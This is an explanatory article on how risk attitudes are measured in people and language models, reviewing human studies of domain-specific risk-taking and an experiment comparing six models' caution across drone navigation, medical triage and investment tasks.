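# Do language models have consistent risk attitudes across different tasks?

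## What a risk attitude is and how it is measured in a model

A risk attitude is how far a chooser departs from the option with the highest average payoff because the outcomes are uncertain. A coin flip for $100 pays $50 on average, so someone who takes a certain $40 instead is risk-averse, and someone who turns down a certain $60 for the flip is risk-seeking. Economists and psychologists have long measured these attitudes in people. More recently, researchers have given similar choices to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

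The question matters in practice because people now let these models advise on investments, sort patients by urgency and operate other software. If a model that is cautious with money is also cautious with patients, a hospital can learn something useful from a cheap test with gambles. Otherwise, it needs to test the model on medical decisions. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from psychology on which a risk attitude is a stable disposition that holds across domains (fields of decision such as investment, medicine or navigation). That definition makes consistency part of what the term means, whereas the narrower one above leaves open whether a chooser has one risk attitude or several.

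### Expected value, certainty equivalent and risk premium

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For example, a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 20 game tokens and a 50% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens.

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the chooser considers as good as the gamble. Suppose a chooser is indifferent between the gamble and 8 tokens for certain. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus the certainty equivalent, 10 − 8 = 2 tokens, or 20% of the expected value. This chooser would give up as much as 2 tokens, on average, to avoid the uncertainty, and so is risk-averse. A risk-neutral chooser has a certainty equivalent of 10 and a premium of zero. A risk-seeking chooser might have a certainty equivalent of 12, which makes the premium −2.

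Sources differ on the sign convention for the risk premium. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities) subtracts the certainty equivalent from the expected value in its appendix, but does the reverse when reporting how models respond to larger stakes. In those results, a negative premium means caution.

Economists usually model risk aversion with a utility function, which converts each amount into a number for how much that amount is worth to the chooser. The chooser then averages the utilities instead of the amounts. The idea is old: Daniel Bernoulli published his theory of the measurement of risk in 1738, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in its entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, and the mathematician Gabriel Cramer had already suggested the square root as the conversion. With u(x) = √x,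 the gamble above works out as follows:

- Expected utility: 0.5 × √20 + 0.5 × √0 ≈ 2.236
- Certainty equivalent: the amount whose square root is 2.236, which is 2.236² = 5
- Risk premium: 10 − 5 = 5

The square root curve flattens as amounts grow, so going from 10 tokens to 20 adds less utility than going from 0 to 10, and the gamble is worth less than a sure 10 tokens. A straight line gives a certainty equivalent of 10. A curve that steepens, such as u(x) = x², gives about 14.1 and describes a risk-seeker.

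The same utility function can produce very different premiums for gambles with the same expected value. If the gamble pays 5 or 15 tokens instead of 0 or 20, the expected value is still 10, but the square-root chooser's certainty equivalent rises from 5 to about 9.3, and the premium shrinks from 5 to 0.7. This complicates comparisons between domains, because an investment and a medical treatment seldom have the same spread of outcomes or the same unit. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore also express the certainty equivalent as a position between each gamble's worst outcome (0) and its best (1). For a 50/50 gamble, 0.5 is risk-neutral in any unit, and lower positions are more cautious. This removes the unit but not the effect of spread. The square-root chooser's position is 0.25 on the wide gamble and 0.43 on the narrow one, so a model's position can differ between domains even when its utility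 function is the same.

### Finding the switching point

To find a certainty equivalent, researchers can use a price list, a technique from experiments on people. The chooser repeatedly picks between the same gamble and a sure payment, which rises from 5 tokens to 15 in steps of one. A chooser who takes the gamble when the sure payment is 7 tokens but takes the payment when it is 9 has a certainty equivalent between 7 and 9. Mikaelson and colleagues give the model each comparison separately, without revealing that it belongs to a list, so the model can't use the range of amounts as a guide. They also present each pair in both orders.

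A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so one pass through the list isn't enough. The researchers ask each question many times (50, in this case), record how often the model takes the sure amount, and fit an S-shaped curve to those proportions:

P(sure amount x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, or −a/b. Two models can have the same certainty equivalent but choose quite differently near it. If a = −8 and b = 1, the certainty equivalent is 8 tokens and the model's choices shift gradually, so it takes a sure 7 about 27% of the time and a sure 9 about 73% of the time. If a = −40 and b = 5, the certainty equivalent is still 8, but the model follows something close to a rule, almost never taking 7 and almost always taking 9.

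The size of the steps in the list limits how precisely it can measure risk attitude. A model that always gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and always takes the sure amount when it is 10 has a crossing near 9.5, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral. A risk-neutral model could choose either option at exactly 10, and one that always gambled there would have a crossing near 10.5. A difference of half a token on such a list therefore needn't reflect a difference in risk attitude.

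The variation between answers comes largely from a setting called sampling temperature. Before a model writes the next fragment of text, it computes a score for every fragment it could write. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the usual procedure for turning scores into text is mathematically the same as adding random noise to each score and writing the fragment with the highest total. Temperature sets the size of the noise. Near zero, the model always writes the fragment with the highest score, so repeating a question gives the same answer every time. At very high temperatures, the scores hardly affect which fragment the model writes.

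Suppose the model has only two possible answers and the score for the sure amount is higher by 1. The model takes the sure amount 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 62% at 2, and more than 99.99% at 0.1. When the two scores are equal, it chooses each answer half the time at every temperature. So for a single-token answer, temperature changes the steepness of the choice curve but not the certainty equivalent. This doesn't necessarily hold when the model writes out its reasoning first, because each word of the reasoning is also chosen partly by chance and can lead to a different conclusion.

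For open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, researchers can read the scores from a single run. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the scores of their main models hidden, so Buchanan and Foster had to estimate those models' choice probabilities from repeated answers. They also found that moving an option to another place in the menu can change the value a model attaches to it. Repeating the question many times in the same order would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

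Price lists are one of several ways to measure risk attitudes. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, asked thirty models to label themselves as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving investors, 180 times each with the order of the labels shuffled. They also asked each model 100 times how much it would put into a risky investment, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the amounts. It takes evidence to show that a model's self-description and the amount it invests reflect the same thing.

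### Misjudged odds and goods that lose their value

A low certainty equivalent can come from misjudging the risk as well as from disliking uncertainty. A risk-neutral chooser who wrongly believes that the 20 tokens arrive with a probability of 40% computes an expected value of 8 tokens, and so has a certainty equivalent of 8. This mistake is unlikely when the probability is stated as 50%, but a triage case or a flight through wind doesn't come with stated odds, and a model that picks the careful action may have overestimated the danger. Sun and colleagues therefore have each model report how risky the situation is before it acts, then measure how its actions depend on the reported risk. A model that picks the most careful action after reporting mild danger counts as cautious, but one that picks the same action after reporting grave danger may not.

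The other complication is that each additional unit of a good can be worth less than the one before. For example, a clinic with eight patients might have to choose between a certain number of doses and an even chance of 20 doses or none. Doses beyond the eighth are useless, so the gamble treats four patients on average. A doctor who only wants to maximize the average number of patients treated should be indifferent between the gamble and four sure doses. The gamble's expected value is 10 doses, so the premium is 6 doses, which looks like extreme caution even though the premium is zero when measured in patients treated.

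The square-root function can't distinguish the falling value of extra units from a dislike of uncertainty, because the same curve represents both. For people and small sums of money, there is an argument that falling value is a poor explanation of risk aversion. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that if someone who maximises expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum whatever. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet however large the gain. A language model has no wealth of its own, so it's unclear what the argument implies for its choices. Mikaelson and colleagues say they didn't try to separate the two explanations. They point out, though, that maximising the plain number of units is strong evidence that a model is risk neutral, unless there is reason to think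 the good becomes more valuable in larger amounts.

Both complications affect comparisons between domains. A model with one fixed attitude to uncertainty can look cautious in medicine and neutral in investment because it misreads symptoms, or because extra doses stop being useful once every patient is treated, while extra money stays useful for longer.

### Stability and consistency

Stability means giving the same answer when someone repeats the task or rewords it without changing its content, such as by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times." Psychologists distinguish agreement between repeats of the same test from agreement between different versions of it, and Mikaelson and colleagues measure both in models. Consistency means agreement across changes that do alter the decision, such as changing the stakes or who benefits. Consistency across domains is consistency when the field of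 decision changes.

A model can have a stable risk attitude within each task but an inconsistent one across tasks. For example, it might choose 8 sure tokens over the gamble in every repetition and wording, but just as reliably choose the risky treatment for a patient. Consistency is harder to establish when a model's answers vary within one domain, because they give no firm value to compare with another domain. Consistency isn't always desirable, since some fields may call for more caution than others.

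Consistency across domains can be absolute or rank-order. A model is consistent in the absolute sense if it is equally cautious in every domain. A group of models is consistent in the rank-order sense if their order from most to least cautious stays the same, even if they all become more or less cautious from one domain to another. The table gives certainty equivalents for three invented models, scaled so that every gamble has an expected value of 10.

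| Invented model | Investment | Medicine | Navigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7.9 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| B | 8.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| C | 8.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

Between investment and medicine, the order stays the same (A is the most cautious, then B, then C), but every model becomes much more cautious, so the models have rank-order consistency without absolute consistency. Between investment and navigation, no model moves by more than 0.2, yet the order is reversed. The levels are nearly constant, but someone who looked only at the ranks would see complete disagreement. Exactly constant levels would keep the order constant too, but these models are so close together that tiny movements reorder them. If all three models maximised expected value everywhere, each would be absolutely consistent, but they would be tied, so there would be no order to preserve.

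### Comparing models across domains

Absolute consistency can be defined for a single model, but rank-order consistency requires comparing several, and the usual evidence for it is a correlation across models. For example, each model could be a dot on a chart, with caution in investment on the horizontal axis and caution in medicine on the vertical axis. If the dots rise from left to right, models that are more cautious in one domain tend to be more cautious in the other.

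Asking one model a thousand more times measures that model more precisely, but it still provides only one data point for a correlation across models. Similarly, weighing one person a thousand times gives a very good estimate of that person's weight but doesn't show whether tall people are heavier. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng collected 180 answers to their first question from each of thirty models, about 5,400 in all, which provide at most thirty data points for a correlation across models. Sun and colleagues tested 100 people and six models, so they have only six data points for models. Closely related models from one developer may not count as fully separate data points.

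With so few models, researchers often compare ranks. Kendall's tau measures the agreement of two rankings. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau ranges from −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to 1 (the rankings are identical). The three models in the table make three pairs. The rankings for investment and medicine put all three pairs in the same order, so tau is 1. The rankings for investment and navigation put all three in the opposite order, so tau is −1. A single model can change tau a lot. If six models keep their order except that one drops from first place to last, 5 of the 15 pairs flip, and tau falls from 1 to (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties.

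Kendall's W extends the comparison to three or more rankings at once. For each model, one adds up its ranks across the domains. If the domains agree, one model collects all the low ranks and another all the high ones, and the sums lie far apart; if they disagree, the sums bunch together. With m domains, n models and no ties, and with S as the sum of the squared distances of the rank sums from their average,

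W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every domain ranks the models in the same order. In the table, model A's ranks are 1, 1 and 3, which sum to 5. The sums for B and C are 6 and 7, so S is 2 and W is 24/216, or about 0.11. If navigation had ranked the models in the same order as the other two domains, the sums would be 3, 6 and 9, and W would be 1. When rankings are unrelated, W averages one divided by the number of rankings, which is about 0.33 for three domains.

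Tau and W use only the order of the models, so a gap of 0.1 tokens between two models counts as much as a gap of 5. Tau can be 1 between investment and medicine even if every model is far more cautious in medicine.

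## Whether people show one risk attitude across domains

How consistent people's risk attitudes appear across domains depends on how they are measured. When people rate how likely they are to take risks in different parts of life, their ratings agree moderately. Their choices of insurance policies agree somewhat less, and their choices in different laboratory games hardly agree. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when one measure doesn't help predict the other. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4% and 0.5 to 25%.

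### The case for separate attitudes

Much of the evidence that people's risk attitudes differ by domain comes from a questionnaire. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked 560 students at Ohio State University to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to do each of 101 risky things. The list included co-signing a friend's car loan (finance), driving home after three drinks (health and safety), bungee jumping (recreation), cheating on an exam (ethics) and speaking up for an unpopular view at a party (social life). The researchers kept the ten most closely related items in each domain and averaged their ratings to give a score for that domain.

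The correlations between the five scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.67 and averaged 0.44. The researchers then revised the items, split finance into investing and gambling, and gave the new version to 357 other students. The average correlation in this group was 0.26. Students who took risks with their health also tended to gamble (0.44), but health risks were almost uncorrelated with investment risks (0.04). Comparing health with investing seems like the natural choice for a model that both invests and triages patients, although the students were rating risks to their own health rather than to other people's.

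Weber and colleagues also invited some of the first group back a month later and classified 116 of them in each domain. They labelled a student risk-averse if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average, risk-seeking if it was more than one above, and neutral otherwise. No student was risk-averse in all five domains, and only four were risk-seeking in all five. The researchers took this as evidence that risk attitudes are domain-specific.

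This is weaker evidence against a shared risk attitude than it sounds. Only 14 to 19 students counted as risk-averse in any one domain, so if the labels in different domains were unrelated, we would expect about 0.01 students to be risk-averse in all five. Four students were risk-seeking in all five, far more than chance would produce. Only two were risk-averse in one domain and risk-seeking in another, whereas unrelated labels would have produced about 33. The researchers chose the returning students to cover the full range of total scores, which probably exaggerates the agreement. Even so, these counts fit a moderate shared tendency better than five separate attitudes.

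The students also rated how risky and how beneficial each activity seemed to them. For each student and domain, Weber and colleagues fitted an equation:

likelihood of doing it = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

A negative b means that the student avoids activities they see as risky. Of the 116 students, 99 had a clearly negative b in at least one domain, and none of those 99 had a clearly positive b in any domain. So a student who goes skydiving usually believes that it is fairly safe or very rewarding, and most of the apparent differences between domains come from differences in perceived risks and benefits. Sun and colleagues also separate perceived risk from attitude toward risk when they ask a model how dangerous a situation is before it acts.

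This attitude is general only in its direction. The size of b in one domain did not correlate significantly with its size in another, so the students who gave the most weight to perceived risk in finance were not reliably the ones who did so in recreation. But each b was estimated from only ten items, and estimates that rough could easily hide a modest correlation.

In *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, Blais and Weber (2006) later shortened the questionnaire and adapted it for a wider range of ages and cultures. They found that risk-taking varied about seven times as much across domains within a person as between people. This is strong evidence against absolute consistency but weaker evidence against rank-order consistency, because much of the variation could come from everyone taking more social risks than ethical ones.

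People may also differ in how consistent they are. *Are risk preferences consistent?* (Soane and Chmiel, 2005) compared attitudes to risk in work, health and personal finance among academics, chess players, firefighters, mountaineers and City of London traders. Some had the same attitude in all three domains and others did not. The consistent group was mostly risk-averse. Its members were also less neurotic, more agreeable and more conscientious than the others, and weighed drawbacks and benefits more uniformly. An average correlation across a whole sample can therefore combine people who behave much the same way everywhere with people who don't.

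### Real insurance choices

*How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied choices with real money at stake rather than ratings of hypothetical activities. When the aluminium company Alcoa introduced new benefits in 2004, its employees had to choose how much cover they wanted for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability. They also decided how to invest their contributions to a 401(k), an American retirement account. In each case the researchers could order the options by their exposure to financial risk. They had complete data for 12,752 employees.

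The table gives the rank correlations (Spearman's, which replace each choice with its rank) between all six decisions.

| | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | 0.40 | | | | |
| Dental | 0.24 | 0.28 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.59 | |
| Retirement investment | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

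The fifteen correlations averaged 0.19. They were highest between similar decisions, and the retirement investment was almost unrelated to the rest. Its correlation with health cover was higher among employees who adjusted their portfolios during the year, but still only about 0.08.

People's insurance choices can be correlated for reasons other than risk attitude. Someone in poor health has good reason to buy more health, drug and disability cover. But when Einav and colleagues controlled for each employee's predicted and actual claims, the average correlation in one of their statistical models fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, so poor health explains little of the pattern. The effect of the format is harder to rule out. Employees chose all five insurance policies from the same worksheet during the same few weeks, and 26% of them took the safest option every time. Some of them may have just ticked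 the most generous option for each policy. The retirement account had a separate menu, which employees could revisit at any time, so the low correlations in the table's bottom row could reflect the change of format as well as the change of domain.

A correlation of 0.19 is not clearly small, because people with exactly the same risk attitude in two domains can produce a correlation near zero if the options are coarse. Suppose prices lead only the boldest employee to take the risky option in one domain, and only the most cautious to take the safe option in the other. The employees' choices would be almost uncorrelated even though each employee has the same risk attitude in both domains.

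Einav and colleagues therefore looked for realistic benchmarks for these correlations. Employees' health cover choices in 2003 correlated only 0.20 with their choices in 2004, after the company had changed the menu of plans. That is no higher than many of the correlations between different kinds of insurance. An employee's other choices also predicted each insurance choice at least four times as well as age, sex, pay and other demographic facts did. But for the retirement investment, demographic facts predicted about ten times as much as the insurance choices did.

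They also found that just over 30% of employees could have made all six choices with a single level of risk aversion, provided that each domain could have its own shift in perceived risk, the same for every employee. Without those shifts, the share fell below 10%. The choices therefore show some rank-order consistency but very little absolute consistency.

*Individual Risk Attitudes*, a survey by Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2005), supports a similar conclusion with a different method. They asked a large representative sample questions about risk, including hypothetical lotteries, and checked the answers against behaviour. The version published in 2011, which Einav and colleagues describe as the closest earlier work to their own, found an important general component of risk attitudes. This component explains little of people's risk-taking in absolute terms but compares well with other predictors.

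### Questionnaires agree and laboratory tasks don't

The studies so far each used one or two kinds of measure. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures to the same 1,507 adults, aged 20 to 36, during day-long sessions in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two came from questionnaires about attitudes, including a general question about risk-taking and the scale by Weber and colleagues. Eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking, drinking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, mostly played for real money. The table gives the average correlation within each group of measures and between groups, after allowing for age, sex and city.

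| | Questionnaires | Reported activities | Behavioural tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Reported activities | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

People's scores on the different tasks correlate less with one another than their questionnaire scores correlate with their reports of smoking and drinking. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages were close to what random ranks would give.

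They then looked for a general factor, a single number per person that captures what many measures have in common. They found one, along with seven narrower factors for matters such as health, finance and traffic. The eight factors together explained 31% of the variation in the measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. The general factor was also very stable, correlating 0.85 with its earlier value among 109 people who repeated all the measures six months later. But it explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks, so there is good evidence for a general risk attitude in what people report about themselves but almost none in how they play for money.

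The same 1,507 people completed six money tasks, and their measured risk attitudes differed widely between tasks. In one task, players pump up a virtual balloon and earn more with each pump until they stop or it bursts. In another, they turn over cards for points and lose if they turn over a bad one. Compared with someone who maximizes expected value, nobody was risk-seeking in the balloon task, but 79% were in the card task. About 13% of people received the same risk label in all six tasks, compared with about 9% when the labels are shuffled at random. Rank correlations between the tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. None of the tasks was presented as a medical or investment decision, so people's risk attitudes differed even without a change of domain.

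One explanation is that people don't bring a fixed preference to a task but form one as they go, using whatever the task makes prominent. They may also use different strategies in different tasks. In three of the six tasks, researchers compared mathematical models of how each person was choosing, and the same model fitted best in all three for only 17% of people. Low stakes are another possible explanation, since a few francs may not engage anyone's real attitude to risk, although the questionnaires involved no stakes and agreed with one another better than the tasks did.

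Questionnaires may agree with each other partly because people who like to think of themselves as daring give daring answers throughout. In the study by Weber and colleagues, students keen to make a good impression reported fewer ethical risks (a correlation of −0.51) and fewer health risks (−0.34). Frey and colleagues reply that self-reports reflect more than self-flattery. They cite a meta-analysis of research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which descriptions by people who knew the participants correlated about 0.5 with the participants' self-descriptions but only about 0.1 with behavioural tasks.

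### Whether noise hides the agreement

The tasks may measure a single risk attitude, but measure it badly. A person who plays the same game twice may choose differently, and this random variation lowers the game's correlation with every other measure. The study by Frey and colleagues gives this explanation some support. Scores on its tasks had an average correlation of 0.46 with scores on the same tasks six months later, compared with 0.68 for the questionnaires.

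Statisticians can correct correlations for noise using each measure's reliability, which is how consistent its results are. A rough calculation from the averages raises the correlation among tasks from 0.08 to about 0.17, among questionnaires from 0.20 to about 0.29, and between tasks and questionnaires from 0.06 to about 0.11. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately. The correlations rose substantially, but the gap between tasks and questionnaires remained. They had little confidence in the corrected values for the tasks, because dividing by a low reliability can greatly inflate a correlation.

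Noise alone doesn't explain another of their results as easily. Several of the tasks involved lotteries with stated odds, and these tasks did share a narrow factor of their own. Combining them should have cancelled much of the random variation, but it didn't make the score much more stable over six months. This suggests that some of what the lottery tasks have in common is a passing state rather than a lasting attitude.

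Tasks can give consistent results when they are similar enough. *Eliciting risk preferences*, a field study with more than 2,000 people, compared a game in which people decide how much to invest with one in which they pick a gamble from an ordered list. It found fairly stable risk attitudes across the two games, which both involve simple, one-off decisions about money. This is evidence that two formats can measure the same thing within one domain, although the balloon and card tasks suggest that we can't assume they do.

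*Do Measures of Risk Attitude in the Laboratory Predict Behavior under Risk* (Charness, Garcia and Offerman, 2019) tests whether laboratory measures predict behavior outside the laboratory. In the Basel and Berlin study, the tasks correlated only 0.03 with reported drinking, smoking, gambling and similar behavior. Weber and colleagues found slightly stronger correlations with a card game for real money, in which 121 students made five choices between a safe pile and a risky one. The number of risky choices correlated 0.28 with the questionnaire's financial score, 0.21 to 0.24 with its scores for health, ethics and recreation, and 0.09 with its social score.

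Questionnaire scores are more closely related to what people say they have done. For health, ethics and recreation, the same students' scores correlated at 0.64 to 0.74 with how often they said they had recently taken such risks, but the correlations were only 0.37 for finance and 0.21 for social life. Both measures are self-reports, however. In a review for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Mata, Frey and colleagues point out that research on risk preference lacks the kind of studies that have shown that intelligence and personality predict later life outcomes.

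### What counts as an ordinary correlation

People's risk attitudes in different domains typically have an average correlation of about 0.2 to 0.45 when the format stays the same. The average was 0.26 and 0.44 in the questionnaires by Weber and colleagues, and 0.27 across the ten pairs of insurance choices at Alcoa. Single pairs vary much more, from −0.15 for gambling and social risks to 0.67 for health and ethics. When the format changes too, correlations are typically between 0 and 0.1, as they are between insurance choices and retirement savings, or between questionnaires and tasks.

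Suppose one person is more cautious than another in one domain. If scores follow a bell curve in both domains, the chance that the same person is also more cautious in the other domain depends on the correlation between the two, as follows.

| Correlation | Same person more cautious in both domains | Equivalent Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.26 |
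| 0.9 | 86% | 0.71 |

If we ranked a set of language models from most to least cautious in investment and again in medicine, a tau of 0.7 between the two rankings would therefore mean the models were much more consistent than people usually are, while a tau of 0.2 would be unremarkable.

The comparison favours the models in one respect. Most of the human figures come from people who answered each question once, and some of the measures are unreliable. In the first version of the questionnaire by Weber and colleagues, people's financial scores correlated only 0.44 with their scores a month later. Averaging a model's repeated answers removes most of this random variation, so models' scores could correlate more strongly across domains than people's even if their underlying attitudes were no more general.

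## An experiment with drone navigation, medical triage and investment

People's risk-taking in one laboratory task is only weakly related to their risk-taking in another, so it would be notable if language models were consistent. Sun and colleagues tested this with six models from 2025: GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google), Grok 4 (xAI), Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) and DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek). Each model did three simulated tasks 100 times each: flying a drone, triaging patients and investing in a market. One hundred people did the same tasks. Five of the models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in every task, but Grok 4 moved from one end of the ranking to the other.

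### How the models rate danger and act

In each task the model receives incomplete information, rates the danger from 0 to 100, and makes a decision that can be more or less cautious. The researchers study how the decision depends on the rating.

The investment task is the simplest. The model sees the last 60 prices of three assets with low, medium and high volatility. The market switches without warning between calm and turbulent periods, and price swings roughly double in the turbulent ones. In a single reply, the model states whether each asset is trending up, down or flat, rates the market from 0 (calm) to 100 (turbulent), and divides its money among the three assets. Putting more into the most volatile asset counts as bolder.

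In the triage task, the model monitors a patient for 9 to 12 time steps. The vital signs are noisy, and the patient can get better or worse. At each step the model rates the patient's risk and can keep monitoring or settle on a category from the Emergency Severity Index, a scale that emergency departments use to decide who needs care first. Category 1 means the patient needs life-saving treatment immediately, and category 5 means the patient needs no particular resources. A lower number counts as more cautious. The analysis uses the last risk rating before the decision.

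The navigation task takes place on a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns. The drone starts at the left edge and has to reach a goal at the right edge of the same row. Walls block parts of the grid, and a hidden wind pushes the drone up to three columns left or right at each step. The model sees only the squares around the drone, and has to work out the wind by comparing where it meant to go with where it went. For the windy steps of each flight, the researchers compute

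strategy index = log(share of moves up or down / share of moves right)

after adding a tiny constant to both shares to avoid dividing by zero. If a model makes 15 moves right and 5 up or down, its index is log(5/15) ≈ −1.1. With 8 moves right and 12 up or down, the index is about 0.4. The researchers count a higher index as more cautious because they see the moves up and down as corrections and the moves right as pressing on. The model rates the danger only after the flight, when it has seen a summary of its collisions and remaining battery.

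### Turning actions into an attitude score

Because the tasks involve different kinds of action, the researchers convert them all to categories from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). Triage already has five categories. For each of the other two tasks, they pool the results of all the models and people and apply k-means clustering, which sorts results into a chosen number of groups, here five, so that each result is close to its group's average. They then order the groups by strategy index for navigation and by average share in the volatile asset for investment.

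These categories have no common unit, so a 3 in navigation isn't necessarily as cautious as a 3 in triage. The method can therefore test whether models rank in the same order of caution across domains, but not whether any model is equally cautious in all of them.

The next step links the ratings to the categories with ordered logistic regression, which extends the S-shaped curve for two options to several ordered ones. For each model and task, the researchers fit

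P(category k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₖ − βx)), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

where x is the danger rating divided by 100. The four thresholds θₖ determine how readily the model uses each category. The slope β is negative if the model becomes more cautious as its rating rises, which was the case for every model in every task. The researchers call β the model's risk sensitivity.

Suppose a model has β = −8 and thresholds of −6, −4, −2 and 0. When it rates the danger at 50, the formula gives a 12% chance of category 1, 50% of category 2 or lower, 88% of category 3 or lower, and 98% of category 4 or lower, so its average category is 2.5. The same calculation gives an average category of 4.4 at a rating of 0 and 1.1 at a rating of 100.

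Plotting the average category against the rating gives a falling curve, and the attitude score is the area under the curve:

attitude score = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

Here E(x) is the average category at rating x. Since x runs from 0 to 1, the area is the average height of the curve, which is 2.59 for the invented model. A lower score means more caution at a given level of perceived danger.

Models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that ignores danger completely and always chooses category 3 scores 3. So does a model that reacts to danger as strongly as possible, choosing category 5 whenever its rating is below 50 and category 1 whenever it is above 50.

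### Results within each task

To test how stable the models were, the researchers ran each task under low-risk, moderate-risk and high-risk conditions, with 30 runs per condition for each model, and cleared the model's memory between runs. The table shows the spread of the danger ratings across identical runs, which is their standard deviation as a percentage of their mean. For example, ratings that average 50 with a standard deviation of 5 have a spread of 10%. It also shows how often a model chose its most common category when its ratings were similar.

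| Model | Rating spread: navigation | Rating spread: triage | Rating spread: investment | Usual category: navigation | Usual category: triage | Usual category: investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.1% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 89% | 91% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.7% | 3.5% | 8.9% | 94% | 100% | 70% |
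| Grok 4 | 24.3% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 78% | 66% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max | 51.6% | 7.6% | 1.5% | 100% | 93% | 96% |

Most of the models were quite stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost the same rating every time. Qwen3-Max's navigation ratings varied enormously, but it acted the same way whenever it gave a similar rating. Grok 4's ratings varied more than most models' in every task, and its actions were erratic too. In triage, it chose its usual category only 66% of the time.

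The percentages for the usual category measure how regular a model's choices are, not how sensible they are, since a model that always chose category 3 would get 100%. The fitted slopes are better evidence that the models' actions depend on their ratings.

The University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026), a news article about the group's next paper, reports that Jing Du, the group's leader, takes this kind of repeatability as a sign that models are more than simple probability machines. This seems too strong, because a model's weights don't change between runs, so the same prompt produces practically the same probabilities each time. A program with a few fixed rules would be even more repeatable. We can only measure a model's risk attitude if its answers are fairly repeatable, but repeatability alone doesn't show that it has one.

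### The order of the models across tasks

The table gives each model's rank by attitude score, from 1 (most cautious) to 6 (boldest).

| Model | Triage | Investment | Navigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The rankings for triage and investment are identical, so Kendall's tau is 1.00. The researchers report a p-value of 0.003, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rankings were unrelated. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, and the test counts both an exact match and an exact reversal, so the p-value is 2/720. Any of the three pairs of tasks could have matched, but the chance of at least one exact match is still at most 3 in 720, or about 0.4%. This match is the study's firmest evidence of consistency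 because it includes all six models.

Grok 4 is the most cautious model in the other tasks but the boldest in navigation, which lowers tau between navigation and each of the other tasks to 0.33 (p = 0.469). Spearman's correlation, which Einav and colleagues used for the Alcoa employees, is only 0.14 because it gives more weight to a single large change in rank.

When Sun and colleagues leave out Grok 4, the other five models rank in the same order in all three tasks (Kendall's W = 1.00, p = 0.017). They conclude that risk attitude is a property of the model rather than of the task, and that Grok 4 is an exception specific to one domain.

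The paper doesn't give W for all six models, but we can calculate it from the ranks. The rank sums, in the order of the table, are 8, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17. The squares of their distances from the average of 10.5 add up to 97.5, so

W = 12 × 97.5 / (3² × (6³ − 6)) = 1170 / 1890 ≈ 0.62

The p-value for W is usually found by comparing m(n − 1)W with a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of tasks and n the number of models. This gives the paper's p-value of 0.017 for the five models, but about 0.10 for all six. The agreement is perfect only when Grok 4 is left out. Leaving out any other model instead gives a W of 0.56 and a p-value of about 0.15.

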